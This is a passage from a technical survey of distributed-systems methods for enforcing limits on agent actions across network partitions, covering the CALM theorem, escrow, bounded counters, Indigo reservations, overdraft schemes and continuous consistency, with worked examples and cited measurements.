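A merge can happen at any time, so this condition must always hold, and the method adds it to the invariant. Each operation then has to pass two checks. To pass the sequential check, it must keep its own replica valid. To pass the concurrent check, it must preserve the merge condition against any remote state that currently satisfies it. For example, the states (4, 5) locally and (4, 6) remotely would merge to a sum of exactly 10. Raising n locally would raise the merged sum to 11, so the operation fails the concurrent check and the designer knows that it needs coordination.

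Nair and colleagues give the rule informally and omit its soundness proof. A tool called Soteria automates the checks and produces a counterexample when one fails, but its results are only as reliable as the invariant and merge rule that the developer supplies.

The main example is an auction. During a network failure, Charlie bids $105 in China, but Alice, in Australia, can't see his bid, so she closes the auction and declares Bob the winner at $100. Locking every bid would prevent this but slow down bidding, which is the common operation. Instead, each replica holds a token that lets it accept bids, and closing the auction requires recalling every token. The same method would fix the logging rule. Sites could write log entries freely while they held tokens, and deleting a volume would require recalling all of them. If one site is unreachable, the deletion has to wait, which is usually acceptable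 for housekeeping.

### Monotone programs and the CALM theorem

Other research studies whether separated machines will reach the same answer, even one that breaks the rules. A program P is *monotone* if more input never makes it retract an output, that is, if P(S) ⊆ P(T) whenever S ⊆ T. The CALM theorem (Consistency As Logical Monotonicity) states that a program has a consistent, coordination-free distributed implementation if and only if it is monotone.

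*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) compares two similar problems. A deadlock is a loop of transactions that each wait for the next. A machine that finds such a loop in partial data can report it at once, because further data can only reveal more loops. Garbage collection looks for objects in memory that nothing refers to. A machine that finds no reference to an object may be missing data about one, so it needs information from all the other machines before it deletes anything. An agent about to wipe a disk has the same problem as the garbage collector. It needs a report from every site to establish that no agent is using the disk, although a single report is enough to establish that one is, and no later message can overturn that.

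"Consistent" here means *confluent*, which is to say that the program produces the same output in whatever order and batches its input arrives. Monotonicity is a separate property that describes how output depends on input. A non-monotone program can still be confluent if it waits for everyone's data, as a careful garbage collector does, but that waiting is coordination. To prove the theorem, Ameloot and colleagues defined a program as coordinating if it must send messages however the data are spread out, even when one machine already holds all of them. Their proof covers networks of machines that run database queries. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) offers a more general proof in terms of distributed computation.

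Neither monotonicity nor confluence guarantees that a limit holds. Bailis's blog post *When Does Consistency Require Coordination?* (2014) gives the example of a counter that sites can only decrease. The program is monotone and every site reaches the same final value, but that value may be negative. The replicated counter that merged to 120 changes behaves the same way, since every site reaches 120 whatever order the messages arrive in. Conversely, consensus protocols such as Paxos are not confluent, because message timing can decide which proposal wins, but they still enforce the rule that all sites agree on one proposal.

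### Complete CALM

The original theorem covers programs with one correct output for each input. An enforcer with one unit left and two requests has two acceptable outputs, since it may approve either request. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the criterion to such cases. It represents a specification as a table of every permitted output for each input, with an ordering that defines when one input or output extends another. The table is *lifted monotone* if, whenever input j extends input i, any finite set of outputs permitted at i has a common extension among the outputs permitted at j. Hellerstein proves that runs of the system can always be reconciled if and only if the table has this property.

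To apply this to the last unit, let an output be the set of approved requests, so that a larger set extends a smaller one. Given requests a and b, the enforcers may approve {a} or {b} but never {a, b}. No permitted output extends both {a} and {b}, so the criterion fails. The criterion holds for the payroll database because any two sets of permitted requests combine into another permitted set.

Hellerstein then gives each site its own history of inputs and outputs, links the histories by the messages sent and received, and shows that the same criterion decides whether they can be reconciled. A corollary, Complete CAP, is that a specification can keep all its permitted outputs both available and consistent in a partition if and only if it is lifted monotone. Gilbert and Lynch's theorem about a single shared value is a special case. The definition requires the sites to be reconcilable on the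 input they have already received between them, because later input that could resolve a conflict may never arrive, and the outside world may already have acted on the outputs.

For specifications that fail, Hellerstein identifies the *commitments*, the irrevocable choices that rule out an alternative. A commitment needs communication only if more than one site could make a conflicting choice. In an election, a voter can't take back a choice of candidate, but voters needn't consult one another because nobody else can cast that ballot. A database can assign each record to one server, which alone decides the order of changes to it. Under a daily limit, using a unit of the allowance is the commitment, and escrow gives each unit a single owner before the links fail.

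## Dividing a limit in advance: escrow and bounded counters

Separate caps of 25 are only one way to divide the daily limit of 100 changes. Any four local caps that add up to 100 will guarantee it:

x_A ≤ a_A, x_B ≤ a_B, x_C ≤ a_C, x_D ≤ a_D, where a_A + a_B + a_C + a_D = 100.

Local caps are stricter than the limit they replace, so a practical scheme needs a way to move capacity between sites while the network is up.

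A *right* is permission for one unit of whatever the limit restricts, here one irreversible change. Exactly one site holds each right at a time, and all the rights together make up the *allowance*. Under escrow, each site can use the rights it holds without coordinating with anyone.

### From bank accounts to disconnected laptops

*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) takes its name from banking, where escrow is money that a bank moves out of an account and holds for a particular purpose. O'Neil designed the method for slow database transactions, such as an order that stays open while the customer decides. Databases usually locked the whole stock record until the order was complete, so no other clerk could sell from that stock. O'Neil's method locks only the quantity that the order needs.

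The database keeps track of the lowest and highest values the stock could reach, whichever open orders go through. Suppose there are 100 items. Order 1 sets aside 50, so the stock could end up anywhere from 50 to 100. Order 2 sets aside 20 on condition that at least 30 remain, and the range becomes 30 to 100. The database would reject a request to set aside another 20 for order 1, because the low figure would fall to 10 and break order 2's condition. A pending delivery of 30 items raises the high figure to 130. Then order 1 goes through, the customer cancels order 2, the delivery arrives, and the low and high figures are both 80.

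Because the database checks each request against the worst case, it can later complete or cancel the accepted orders in any sequence. O'Neil saw that this would help when communication lines fail. A company closing a deal on several continents moves the necessary funds into escrow rather than freezing its bank account until the deal is done, so a broken line ties up only those funds.

In this design, one database still held each count. *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) gave each site its own limit and a safe procedure for changing it. In the paper's example, two air bases must keep at least 100 aircraft between them. If each has 80 aircraft and a local floor of 50, each can send away 30 without consulting the other. A base that wants to lower its floor by 5 asks the other to raise its floor by 5. The other base may decline. If it agrees, it raises its floor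 and then sends a message, and the first base lowers its own floor only after the message arrives. This order keeps the sum of the floors at 100 or more. If the network loses the message, the floors add up to 105, so the bases can send away five fewer aircraft without consulting each other, but they still keep at least 100 between them.

The same procedure works for a ceiling, provided the site giving up capacity lowers its own limit before the other site raises its limit. Neither site locks the other's data, and both keep working throughout. Each message gives the size of a change, so messages can arrive in any order. But each message must be applied only once, because a site that applied a five-unit increase twice would gain ten units.

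Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina also estimated that their method would process 25% to 83% more transactions per second than two-phase commit, a standard protocol in which the sites exchange messages for every transaction. The gain depended on the assumed overheads, and the estimate applied when no transaction ran into a limit or a lock.

Researchers on mobile databases applied escrow to clients that were expected to go offline, such as a salesperson's laptop. In 1997, Walborn and Chrysanthis proposed "compacts", which package data with the methods and rules a mobile client needs to process transactions while disconnected. In *Reservations for Conflict Avoidance in a Mobile Database System* (2003), Preguiça, Martins and colleagues added a time limit by granting reservations under a *lease*, which expires at a set time unless its holder renews it, so a laptop that never reconnects does not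 hold its share forever.

Each update in this system is a small program that runs first on the client and later at the server. The client checks whether its reservations guarantee the same result in both places. If they do, the salesperson can promise the goods at once. Otherwise the update is tentative, and it may include its own rules for detecting and resolving conflicts. An irreversible action can't be tentative, so it has to wait until the result is guaranteed.

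### The bounded counter

The four sites in the running example need a scheme that lets any site pass rights to any other without a central server, even if messages arrive late, twice or out of order. Balegas, Serra and colleagues designed the *bounded counter* for these conditions in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015). This replicated counter enforces a numeric limit by recording which site holds which rights. The overview *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) describes it as escrow packaged inside a conflict-free replicated data type, a kind of data that sites can change separately and then merge automatically.

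The original version keeps a number above a floor, so a right permits a decrease. The same method keeps a number below a ceiling if a right permits an increase. For the daily limit, a right permits one change, and every site stores a copy of a table R and a list U:

- R[i][i] is the number of rights created at site i.
- R[i][j] is the total number of rights that site i has ever transferred to site j.
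- U[i] is the number of rights that site i has used.

The number of rights that site i has left is

rights(i) = R[i][i] + Σ_{j≠i} R[j][i] − Σ_{j≠i} R[i][j] − U[i],

or in words, the rights created there, plus those received, minus those given away, minus those used. Four operations change the record:

1. *Create.* To create n rights at site i, add n to R[i][i].
2. *Use.* If rights(i) ≥ n, add n to U[i] and admit the action. Otherwise refuse it.
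3. *Transfer.* If rights(i) ≥ n, add n to R[i][j]. Otherwise refuse.
4. *Merge.* When another site's copy arrives, keep the larger value of each entry in R and U.

In a shop's stock counter, any site can create rights, because new stock allows more sales. The daily limit is different, since nothing restores a wiped disk. The operator creates 100 rights at the start of the day, and the enforcers must not be able to create more.

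The record holds running totals instead of balances because of the merge rule. A running total only grows, so the larger of two values is always the later one. A balance can also fall, so the larger one may be out of date. If A started with 40 rights and used 35, a merge that kept the larger balance could restore the old figure of 40.

The full table has n² entries for n sites, which is small for a few data centres. For larger systems, Balegas and colleagues show that each site needs to store only about 4n numbers, because it never needs a record of transfers between two other sites.

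### Why the limit holds

Only site i changes row i of R and the entry U[i]. These contain everything that reduces the site's rights, namely what it has used and what it has given away, so its own copy of them is always current. The only entries in its formula that other sites write are the incoming transfers, R[j][i]. Those totals only grow, so an out-of-date copy can make the site underestimate its rights but never overestimate them.

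Let r_i be the true number of rights at site i, given by the formula with each entry taken from the site that writes it. The enforcer at site i admits a use or transfer of n rights only if its own estimate of r_i is at least n. That estimate never exceeds r_i, so no operation at site i can make r_i negative, and operations at other sites can only increase it.

Now add up r_i over all the sites. Each transfer counts once as a gain and once as a loss, so the transfers cancel:

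Σ r_i = Σ R[i][i] − Σ U[i].

Every r_i is at least zero, so Σ U[i] ≤ Σ R[i][i] = 100, which means the sites can never use more rights than the operator created.

The argument holds during any partition because it doesn't depend on when or whether messages arrive. It does require each site's enforcer to process operations on the counter one at a time, since otherwise two agents could use the same right at once. The enforcer must also recover from a crash with its own row intact. Balegas and colleagues assume both. They also wrote the design in TLA, a formal specification language, and the checking tool found no violation in the cases it generated.

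### The four sites during a partition

Suppose the operator creates 40 rights at A, 30 at B, 20 at C and 10 at D. Before any agent has used one, the network splits into {A, B} and {C, D}.

A uses 35 of its rights and B uses 10. B then transfers 15 to A by adding 15 to R[B][A] in its own copy and sending that copy to A. Until the copy arrives, A's formula gives 40 − 35 = 5, so A must refuse a job of six changes even though it actually holds 20 rights. After the merge, the formula gives 40 + 15 − 35 = 20. If the same message arrives again, the total doesn't change, because the merge keeps the larger of the two values and both are 15.

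Meanwhile C uses all 20 of its rights and has to refuse the next request. D transfers 5 rights to C, and C uses those too. When the links return and the copies merge, every site has the following record. Each row belongs to one site, and the entry in that site's own column is the number of rights created there.

| | To A | To B | To C | To D | Used | Rights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 20 |
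| **B** | 15 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The sites have used 35 + 10 + 25 = 70 rights, and 30 remain.

The total could not have passed 100 at any point. A and B held 70 rights between them when the partition began. Transfers between the two left that sum unchanged, and no rights could arrive from C or D, so A and B could make at most 70 changes before the links returned. C and D could make at most 30. A transfer from D to A recorded while the link was down would not have broken the limit, because D's rights would have fallen at once and A's would have risen only after reconnection.

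Just before the links return, A must refuse any job of more than 20 changes, B and D must refuse any job of more than 5, and C must refuse every job. B could transfer its last 5 rights to A, which could then accept a job of 25 changes. But A must still refuse a job of 26, even though the four sites hold 30 unused rights in total, because it cannot reach D's 5.

A's copy shows a total of only 45 changes at this stage because it doesn't include the 25 at C. The stale total does no harm, since A's enforcer checks A's own rights, not the total.

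### Floors, ceilings and several resources

Some quantities need a minimum as well as a maximum. For example, an operator may want between 10 and 50 copies of a monitoring agent to run at all times. Balegas and colleagues handle such a range by combining two bounded counters and updating both at every operation.

With 30 copies running and limits of 10 and 50, the sites together hold 20 rights to start a copy and 20 rights to stop one. Starting a copy uses up a start right and creates a stop right, and stopping a copy does the reverse. If B holds 5 of each and starts three copies, it has 2 start rights and 8 stop rights left. Across all sites there are now 33 copies, 17 start rights and 23 stop rights, so the sites still can't start copies beyond 50 or stop them below 10. Enforcers can refuse deliberate stops but can't prevent crashes, so a power failure can still take the number below 10.

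An action may also count against several limits at once, say one irreversible change and $300 of spending. Each resource then has its own counter, and each site holds a vector of rights with one number per resource. The enforcer admits an action only if the site has enough rights for every resource the action uses, and it deducts all the amounts in a single step. The proof above applies to each resource separately.

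The more kinds of resource an action uses, the more likely it is that no single agent's share covers it. If A holds 20 changes and $200 while B holds no changes and $1,000, neither can approve a single $300 change, although together they have enough for four.

### Tests on a working network

Balegas and colleagues built the bounded counter on Riak, a database that stores values under keys, and ran it in three Amazon data centres in the eastern United States, the western United States and Europe. A message from one data centre to another and its reply took about 80 to 160 milliseconds.

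They compared it with two alternatives. In the weakly consistent version, each client read the nearest copy of an ordinary Riak counter and reduced it if the value was positive. In the strongly consistent version, one data centre held the counter and every client sent its requests there. In the main speed test, clients shared a single counter with a limit too far away to reach. Each client waited 100 milliseconds between operations. 80% of the operations used rights and 20% created them.

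Under light load, the median operation took 2 milliseconds with the weak counter and 4 to 8 with the bounded counter. The strong counter took 5 milliseconds for clients near its data centre but about 170 for the others. Under heavy load, simultaneous writes to the same strong counter made one another fail, so half of all operations failed with 100 clients and 90% with 200.

The weak counter reached about 3,000 decreases per second on a single counter and 9,000 when clients spread their work over 100 counters. The bounded counter had a higher peak in both tests because the prototype combined many operations into one write to storage, not because of escrow. With that feature switched off, it was much slower than the weak counter in the single-counter test. Balegas and colleagues note that the weak counter could also combine operations this way. The results therefore support only the modest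 claim that escrow adds a few milliseconds to an operation and avoids the long wait for a distant data centre.

Another test started a counter with 6,000 rights and let five clients use them up. Most operations stayed fast because sites topped up their rights in the background. A site running low requested rights from the site that seemed to have the most, asking for half the difference between them, and no site gave away more than half of its rights per request. Each request included the number of rights the requesting site had already recorded from that source, so the source could ignore repeats of requests it had already met. A few operations still had to wait for rights from another data centre, mostly near the end. Once all the rights were gone, the sites refused requests immediately.

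In this test, only the weak counter exceeded its limit, and the excess grew with the number of clients. The network was working throughout, so slow updates alone were enough to cause the excess.

None of the tests involved cutting the links between data centres. The claim about partitions follows from the design, because each side can keep using the rights it holds and only transfers between the sides stop.

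### Reservations for rules that are not sums

Balegas, Duarte and colleagues (2015), in *Putting Consistency Back into Eventual Consistency*, extended escrow to other kinds of rule in a system called Indigo. A programmer writes down the rules and the effects of each operation. An automated theorem prover then looks for operations that could break a rule if different sites ran them at the same time. For each conflict, the programmer can either let the system repair the damage afterwards, where possible, or prevent the conflict by requiring a site to obtain a right, called a *reservation*, in advance.

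Identifiers are the easiest to divide. Each site gets its own suffix or range of numbers. Indigo can divide time in a similar way by giving one site sole use of an interval. If site A holds midnight to 2:00 and site B holds 2:00 to 4:00, both can schedule maintenance without the risk of their jobs overlapping.

Locks cover rules about actions that must not happen together. Suppose agents at any site may send work to a server, and may also wipe the server, but no site may wipe it while another is sending work. For each server, Indigo would keep a lock with three kinds of right:

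- *Shared forbid* blocks wiping. Any number of sites can hold it, and each holder may send work to the server.
- *Shared allow* permits wiping, and again any number of sites can hold it.
- *Exclusive allow* permits wiping at one site only.

While one site holds a right of one kind, no other site can hold a right of a different kind. If all four sites hold the shared forbid right, they can all send work without asking each other. A site that wants to wipe the server must first get every other site to give up its forbid right. The tokens in Nair and colleagues' auction work the same way.

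Exclusive allow also suits a role that only one holder may fill at a time. The site with the exclusive right to make appointments can fill a vacancy without consulting the others. Every other site must refuse to appoint anyone, even if the current holder of the role has vanished.

A set of such locks protects a customer's last backup. Suppose there are copies at A, B and C. To delete the copy at A, a site needs the right to delete that copy and a right that blocks the deletion of another existing copy. A and B can both delete theirs if they both block deletion at C, and C's copy then can't be deleted until they release the block. If the only copies are at A and B, they can't both delete, because each would have to block the other's deletion.

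Indigo also handles the case in which sites A and B both record the same copy as stopped. In the scheme for 10 to 50 copies, each record would create a right to start a copy, so the sites could later exceed the cap.

Indigo doesn't create a right when a stop is recorded. One designated site later counts the running copies and unused rights, and issues only enough new rights to bring the total up to the cap. With a cap of 50, 44 copies running and 4 unused rights across the sites, it issues 2 more. A component without the designated site therefore can't replace stopped copies once its existing rights run out.

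The table shows what each kind of reservation permits during a partition.

| Rule | What a site holds in advance | What sites can still do when isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers are unique | Its own suffix or range | Every site issues identifiers |
| Maintenance jobs don't overlap | An interval of time | Each site schedules jobs within its interval |
| At most one agent holds a role | The exclusive right to appoint | Only the holder of that right appoints |
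| No site wipes a server in use | A shared right that blocks wiping | Every holder sends work; no site wipes |
| At least one backup survives | The right to delete one copy and a block on deleting another | A site with both rights deletes its copy |
| At most 50 copies run | Rights to start copies | Each site starts copies until its rights run out |

### How Indigo performed

Balegas and colleagues tested Indigo in the same three regions with two applications. One counted how often each of 1,000 online advertisements had appeared, with a cap for each, and the other managed game tournaments. In the tournament workload, 82% of operations only read data, 4% made changes that required no rights, and 14% made changes that required them.

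The researchers compared Indigo with the underlying database, which enforces no such rules, and with two centralised designs. One sent every operation to a single data centre, while the other, RedBlue, sent only those that could break a rule. They emulated both with Indigo's own software, so the results don't show how independently built versions would perform.

Indigo ran nearly as fast as the unprotected database in both applications. The advertisement test was the most favourable case for escrow, because the caps were too high to reach and sites could obtain their rights in advance. Indigo's advantage over RedBlue was smaller in the tournament test, where RedBlue handled only slightly less work because most of its operations could also run locally.

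The delays from Indigo's locks fell on the rare operations. Enrolling a player took almost no time at a data centre that already held the shared right blocking the tournament's removal. Removing a tournament was slow because a data centre first had to recall that right from the others, and none of them could release it while an operation there was using it.

When one data centre began with all the rights to show advertisements, operations at the others were slow until they received a batch of rights. Requiring operations to satisfy more caps at once reduced peak throughput but did not make each operation noticeably slower.

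On a laptop, the analysis found the conflicts in 19 milliseconds for the advertisement application, 730 for the tournaments and 320 for a standard online shop benchmark.

### Where division does not help

Some permissions can't be divided. Suppose only one agent at a time may control a water pump, and operators on both sides of a partition need to adjust it. If A holds the permission, the agents at C must leave the pump alone until the links return, however urgent their reason. The operator could give A the morning and C the afternoon if the sites' clocks agree, but then each side has to wait its turn.

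Dividing a limit in advance can block actions that the whole limit would allow. A cap of three changes leaves at least one of four sites with none. Large requests can also fail. If four sites each hold $25 of a $100 budget, none can approve a $60 purchase, although the budget would cover it.

If two sites must always show the same value, there is no slack to divide between them, because any change at one requires an immediate change at the other. For numbers, Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina suggest replacing equality with a tolerance. For example, the rule that A and B differ by at most 5 can be written as two inequalities, A − B ≤ 5 and B − A ≤ 5, both of which the demarcation protocol can handle. A tolerance doesn't work for values such as passwords, which must match exactly.

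Rules about chains of relationships are also hard to divide. Suppose agents can delegate tasks to one another, and the operator forbids loops in which a task comes back to the agent that first delegated it. Site A can let agent 1 delegate to agent 2 while site C lets agent 2 delegate to agent 1, and the merged record then contains a loop. Indigo can't express rules about paths of any length, so the programmer must substitute a coarser rule, such as allowing only the site that holds an exclusive lock to approve new delegations. This prevents loops, but it also stops every other site from approving harmless delegations during a partition.

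## The cost of a strict limit, and the alternative of a bounded overshoot

Escrow keeps the limit of 100 during any partition, but some of the 100 rights may be held by sites that don't need them. *Stranded allowance* means rights that other sites need but can't reach because the holder is cut off, idle or lost. The amount of work this prevents depends on how demand varies, and a simple probability model can estimate it.

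### What equal shares lose

Suppose the links between A, B, C and D are down for a day and each site holds 25 rights. Requests arrive independently at each site at a constant average rate of 20 a day, so the number per day follows a Poisson distribution with mean 20. Each request needs one right, and agents do not retry after a refusal. The four sites together hold 100 rights, 20 more than the expected total of 80 requests.

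The probability that a given site receives more than 25 requests is

P(X > 25) = 1 − Σ_{n=0}^{25} e^{−20} 20ⁿ / n! ≈ 0.112.

The probability that all four sites have enough rights is 0.888⁴ ≈ 0.62, so at least one runs out on about 38% of such days. If the sites shared a single pool of 100, they would run out only when their total demand, which is Poisson with mean 80, exceeded 100. The probability of that is about 1.3%. To match the pool's reliability with equal shares, the operator would have to issue 33 rights to each site, or 132 in all.

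The effect looks milder when measured by the number of refusals. With equal shares, sites refuse about 1.3 of the 80 requests on an average day, compared with about 0.05 with the pool. Using equal shares therefore loses less than 2% of the work, although it leads to some 25 times as many refusals. Sites that admit requests in order of arrival refuse the last ones of the day, however urgent, so an operator may want each site to reserve its last few rights for emergencies.

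The pool does better because a busy day at one site usually coincides with an ordinary day elsewhere. If all four sites always had the same number of requests, the pool would run out on the same days as the shares, and dividing it would make no difference. A trigger shared by the sites, such as the price alert in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, tends to make them all busy at once, and then both the pool and the shares run out.

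### Choosing the shares

Equal shares work well when every site expects the same demand. Suppose instead that A expects 65 requests a day and the other sites expect 5 each. If every site held 25 rights, A would refuse about 40 requests while about 60 rights went unused elsewhere.

Shares in proportion to demand (82, 6, 6 and 6) are much better, but each small site still runs out on 24% of days, and at least one site does on about 57%. Small sites need a larger margin relative to their demand, because a Poisson variable with mean m has a standard deviation of √m. A better rule gives each site its expected demand m_i plus the same number z of standard deviations:

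a_i = m_i + z√m_i, where z = (L − Σ m_i) / Σ √m_i.

Here z is about 1.35 and the shares are 76, 8, 8 and 8. Each site then runs out on 7% or 8% of days, and at least one site runs out on about 26% of days. The rule assumes that all refusals are equally bad. If D's few requests are mostly urgent repairs, D should have a larger share.

An operator can also keep some rights in *reserve* at the central authority, for example by giving each site 20 and holding back 20. This works well when the enforcers lose contact with one another but can still reach the authority. If they lose contact with the authority too, they can't use the reserve, and in the equal-demand example at least one site runs out of rights on 90% of days.

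Some disconnections are predictable, such as those caused by cable maintenance or by a laptop leaving the office. The sites can then rebalance in advance, as long as the transfers arrive before the link goes down. Any sites that will stay connected count as one pool. Suppose 60 rights are left at noon and D will be offline until midnight. Each of the four sites expects 10 more requests in that time, so the three connected sites expect 30 between them. The rule above gives D 17 rights and the others 43, and each side then has only about a 1% chance of running out.

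Growth in the number of agents is harder to plan for. If the number of agents at C doubles after the operator has fixed the shares, expected demand at C rises to 40 requests, and its 25 rights run out on 99% of days. The limit still holds because the new agents draw on the same 25 rights, but it can fail if new sites or agents bring rights of their own. If somebody starts a fifth site, E, during the partition, and its configuration file allots 20 rights to each of five sites, the total can reach 120, because A, B, C and D still hold 25 each. E must therefore start with no rights and obtain them from a site it can reach.

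### Paying for the worst case

So far, every action has used exactly one right. But the price of a call to a language model depends on the length of the reply, which is unknown before the call. An enforcer that must never exceed a budget therefore has to set aside the highest possible price before the call and return the unspent part afterwards.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) examines what happens with and without this precaution. It catalogues 63 confirmed budget overruns between 2023 and 2026, drawn from public reports on 21 software projects for building agents. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending in the costliest overrun. Khan selected the projects partly for signs of budget trouble and searched their reports for words such as "budget" and "runaway", so the catalogue shows that overruns recur in many independent projects, but not how common they are.

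Another 47 entries record missing budget controls or requests for them. Across all 110 entries, the largest group (27) concerns agents that keep retrying a failed step. Eleven concern an agent that delegates to several others at once, all of which check the shared budget before any of them has recorded its spending. This is the same problem that isolated sites have, but it occurs inside a single program with no network failure.

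Khan reproduced it with three child agents. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, but the enforcer had to set aside 31.

| How the children share the budget | Budget | Children admitted | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared, with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Divided equally | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided equally | 100 | 3 | 69 |

When the budget of 60 units was divided equally, each child held 20, too few for a reservation of 31, so none of them did any work, although the whole budget would have been enough for two calls. Khan ran each arrangement 30 times and got the same result every time. Because the runs were almost deterministic, they demonstrate the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

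Over 5,190 calls, the default price estimator set aside a median of 2.51 times the actual cost and a mean of 6.20 times. An estimator that adapts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.11. Exact counts of the text to be processed brought it close to 1, but each count required a network round trip of roughly one to two seconds, which an isolated site can't make.

In a live test with a budget of $0.05, Khan's software completed 22 of 40 tasks, refused 18 and stopped at $0.0404. The average task cost about $0.0018 and the reservations were 5.64 times the cost, or about $0.0104, so the last $0.0096 was too little to start another task. Dividing a budget multiplies this loss. If four isolated sites had held $0.0125 each and every task had matched these averages, each site could have run two tasks before its balance fell below $0.0104. The same $0.05 would have paid for 8 tasks instead of 22.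 (Khan's software works inside one program and does not itself divide budgets between machines.)

### Allowing a limited overshoot

An operator who finds these losses too high can let the total exceed the cap by some amount, called the *overshoot*. If isolated sites all act on the last shared total, as in the noon partition, each can spend all that remains under the cap. With 60 left, four sites can spend 240, an overshoot of 180.

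A compromise is to give each site its share a_i and an *overdraft* e_i, a number of extra units that it may use when its rights run out. Site i then uses at most a_i + e_i, and since the shares add up to L,

Σ x_i ≤ Σ (a_i + e_i) = L + Σ e_i.

The overshoot is at most the sum of the overdrafts, however long the partition lasts. Relying on a stale total is an extreme case. With 60 left, each of the four sites has a proper share of 15 but acts as if it had all 60, so each can overdraw by 45, for a total overshoot of up to 180.

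The table compares several arrangements over one day, with the equal Poisson demand used above. The sites do not communicate, except in the first row.

| Arrangement | Days when a site or the pool runs out | Average refusals per day | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool of 100 | 1.3% | 0.05 | 100 |
| 25 rights at each site | 38% | 1.3 | 100 |
| 25 rights and an overdraft of 5 at each site | 5% | 0.13 | 120 |
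| Each site enforces 100 alone | almost never | almost none | 400 |

An overdraft of 5 at each of the four sites removes about nine-tenths of the refusals. The total can then reach 120, but it can exceed 100 only on days when the sites together receive more than 100 requests, about 1.3% of days. This figure assumes that demand at each site is independent. After an event that prompts every agent to act, all four sites may use their full overdrafts on the same afternoon, so an operator should choose overdrafts whose sum is tolerable.

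Some budget tools for agents already allow this kind of overdraft, though perhaps not by design. Khan tested two that track spending but check the total only after each call returns, so they allow one call too many before blocking the next. The tools exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. If ten agents have calls in progress, the excess can be ten calls.

### Continuous consistency

Overdrafts limit how much a site may spend. Another approach limits how inaccurate a site's information may become. Yu and Vahdat (2000), in *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Consistency Model for Replicated Services*, call it continuous consistency, because it covers the range between strong consistency and no guarantee at all. The programmer defines a *conit*, short for "consistency unit", such as the seats on one flight or the day's count of irreversible changes. Each replica then has three limits for that conit:

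- **Numerical error** is the total weight of the updates that other replicas have accepted and this one has not received. The programmer chooses the weights, for example 1 per change or the price of a purchase.
- **Order error** is the total weight of the updates that this replica has applied provisionally and might have to undo once the replicas settle on a final order.
- **Staleness** is the time that may pass before this replica receives an update accepted elsewhere.

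If all three limits are zero, the system is strongly consistent. A replica can enforce its own limits on order error and staleness by fetching updates before it answers a request, but the other replicas have to enforce its limit on numerical error, because it has no record of the updates it has missed.

They divide the permitted error among themselves. If replica j may have a numerical error of at most ε_j and there are n replicas, each of the other n − 1 may hold at most

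ε_j / (n − 1)

of updates that j has not received. Before it accepts an update that would take it past this share, it has to send j the missing ones. With four sites and a limit of 15 at each, A may admit five changes that D doesn't know about. A sixth has to wait until A has updated D.

Increases and decreases need separate counts. Suppose A starts five agents and stops five. If A let these cancel, it would record a difference of zero at D. But if D has received only the five stops, through another site, its count is wrong by five.

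Bounding the error also bounds the overshoot. Suppose each site admits a change only if its own count, including that change, is at most L. When a site admits the day's last change, its count is at most L and is missing at most ε, so the true total is at most L + ε. The total can reach this bound. With L = 100, if the links fail when every site's count is 95, each of the four sites can admit five more, for a total of 115. If the total must never exceed 100, the operator can set L to 85.

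One application that Yu and Vahdat tested is similar to a cap on agents. Three front-end machines forwarded requests to web servers and had to stop when the number of outstanding requests from ordinary customers reached a limit. To keep their counts consistent, the machines exchanged 300 messages when no error was allowed, 46 when a relative error of 30% was allowed, and 16 when 100% was allowed.

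### How much availability the tolerance buys

In *The Costs and Limits of Availability for Replicated Services*, Yu and Vahdat (2001) measured how many updates a system can accept under different error limits. They ran a replicated message board on seven machines across the internet for 24 hours at a time. With a numerical error limit of 6, which let each replica hold one update that another had not received, the system accepted 98.6% of about 120,700 updates. With an order error limit of 1 and no limit on numerical error, it accepted 99.5% of about 60,400.

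Most of their other results come from eight emulated replicas, each receiving an update every ten seconds while the experimenters broke connections on a schedule. They also calculated the highest availability any protocol could achieve under the same failures. When no numerical error was allowed, this upper bound fell from nearly 100% to 84% as the average failure rate rose from 0.1% to 4%.

The timing of a replica's updates mattered as much as the limit itself. The basic protocol waited until a limit forced it to communicate, which saved messages, but a replica could then enter a partition with its tolerance already used up. A modified version sent updates as early as possible. At a failure rate of about 1%, the share of updates the basic protocol accepted was about 1 percentage point below the theoretical maximum, while the modified version came close to the maximum. With a voting protocol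 for order error and a failure rate above 4%, early communication raised availability from about 84% to more than 96%. Sites that share rights should likewise rebalance them while the network works, although this requires more messages.

Adding replicas did not always help. Yu and Vahdat assumed that extra replicas let more clients reach the service, but the other replicas also have to keep each new one up to date. In one calculation with no numerical error permitted, four replicas were best at a failure rate of about 1%.

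In all these tests, nearly every partition cut off single replicas, and the simulated failures lasted about two minutes on average. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a network split in half for several hours.

### A long partition still ends in refusal

At an update every ten seconds, a numerical error limit of 70 lets each of eight replicas accept ten updates that another has not received, which takes 100 seconds. In general, if each site receives λ requests per unit of time, the tolerance lasts on average

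ε / ((n − 1)λ).

For the four sites, with 20 requests a day each and an error limit ε of 15, the delay is six hours. Doubling ε doubles both the delay and the possible overshoot. No finite ε can guarantee that updates continue throughout a partition of unknown length, and Yu and Vahdat acknowledge that a long enough partition will block them.

Numerical error limits can block changes even at sites that are still connected. Suppose only D loses contact. A, B and C can each admit five changes, after which D's count could be wrong by 15 and they must refuse any more. D can also admit five. If this happens at noon with 40 changes left, the sites make 20 and leave 20 unused, whereas escrow with ten rights at each site would permit all 40.

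Keeping D's figure accurate requires this. If the operator cares only about the cap, escrow is the better tool. Continuous consistency is useful when agents at D need the total itself, for instance to decide whether to begin a large job. Yu and Vahdat suggest that the system could temporarily drop a minority group that has been out of contact for too long, so that the others can proceed. But they note that this improves availability only if the system can accurately predict later failures and requests.

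### The case for wildfire response

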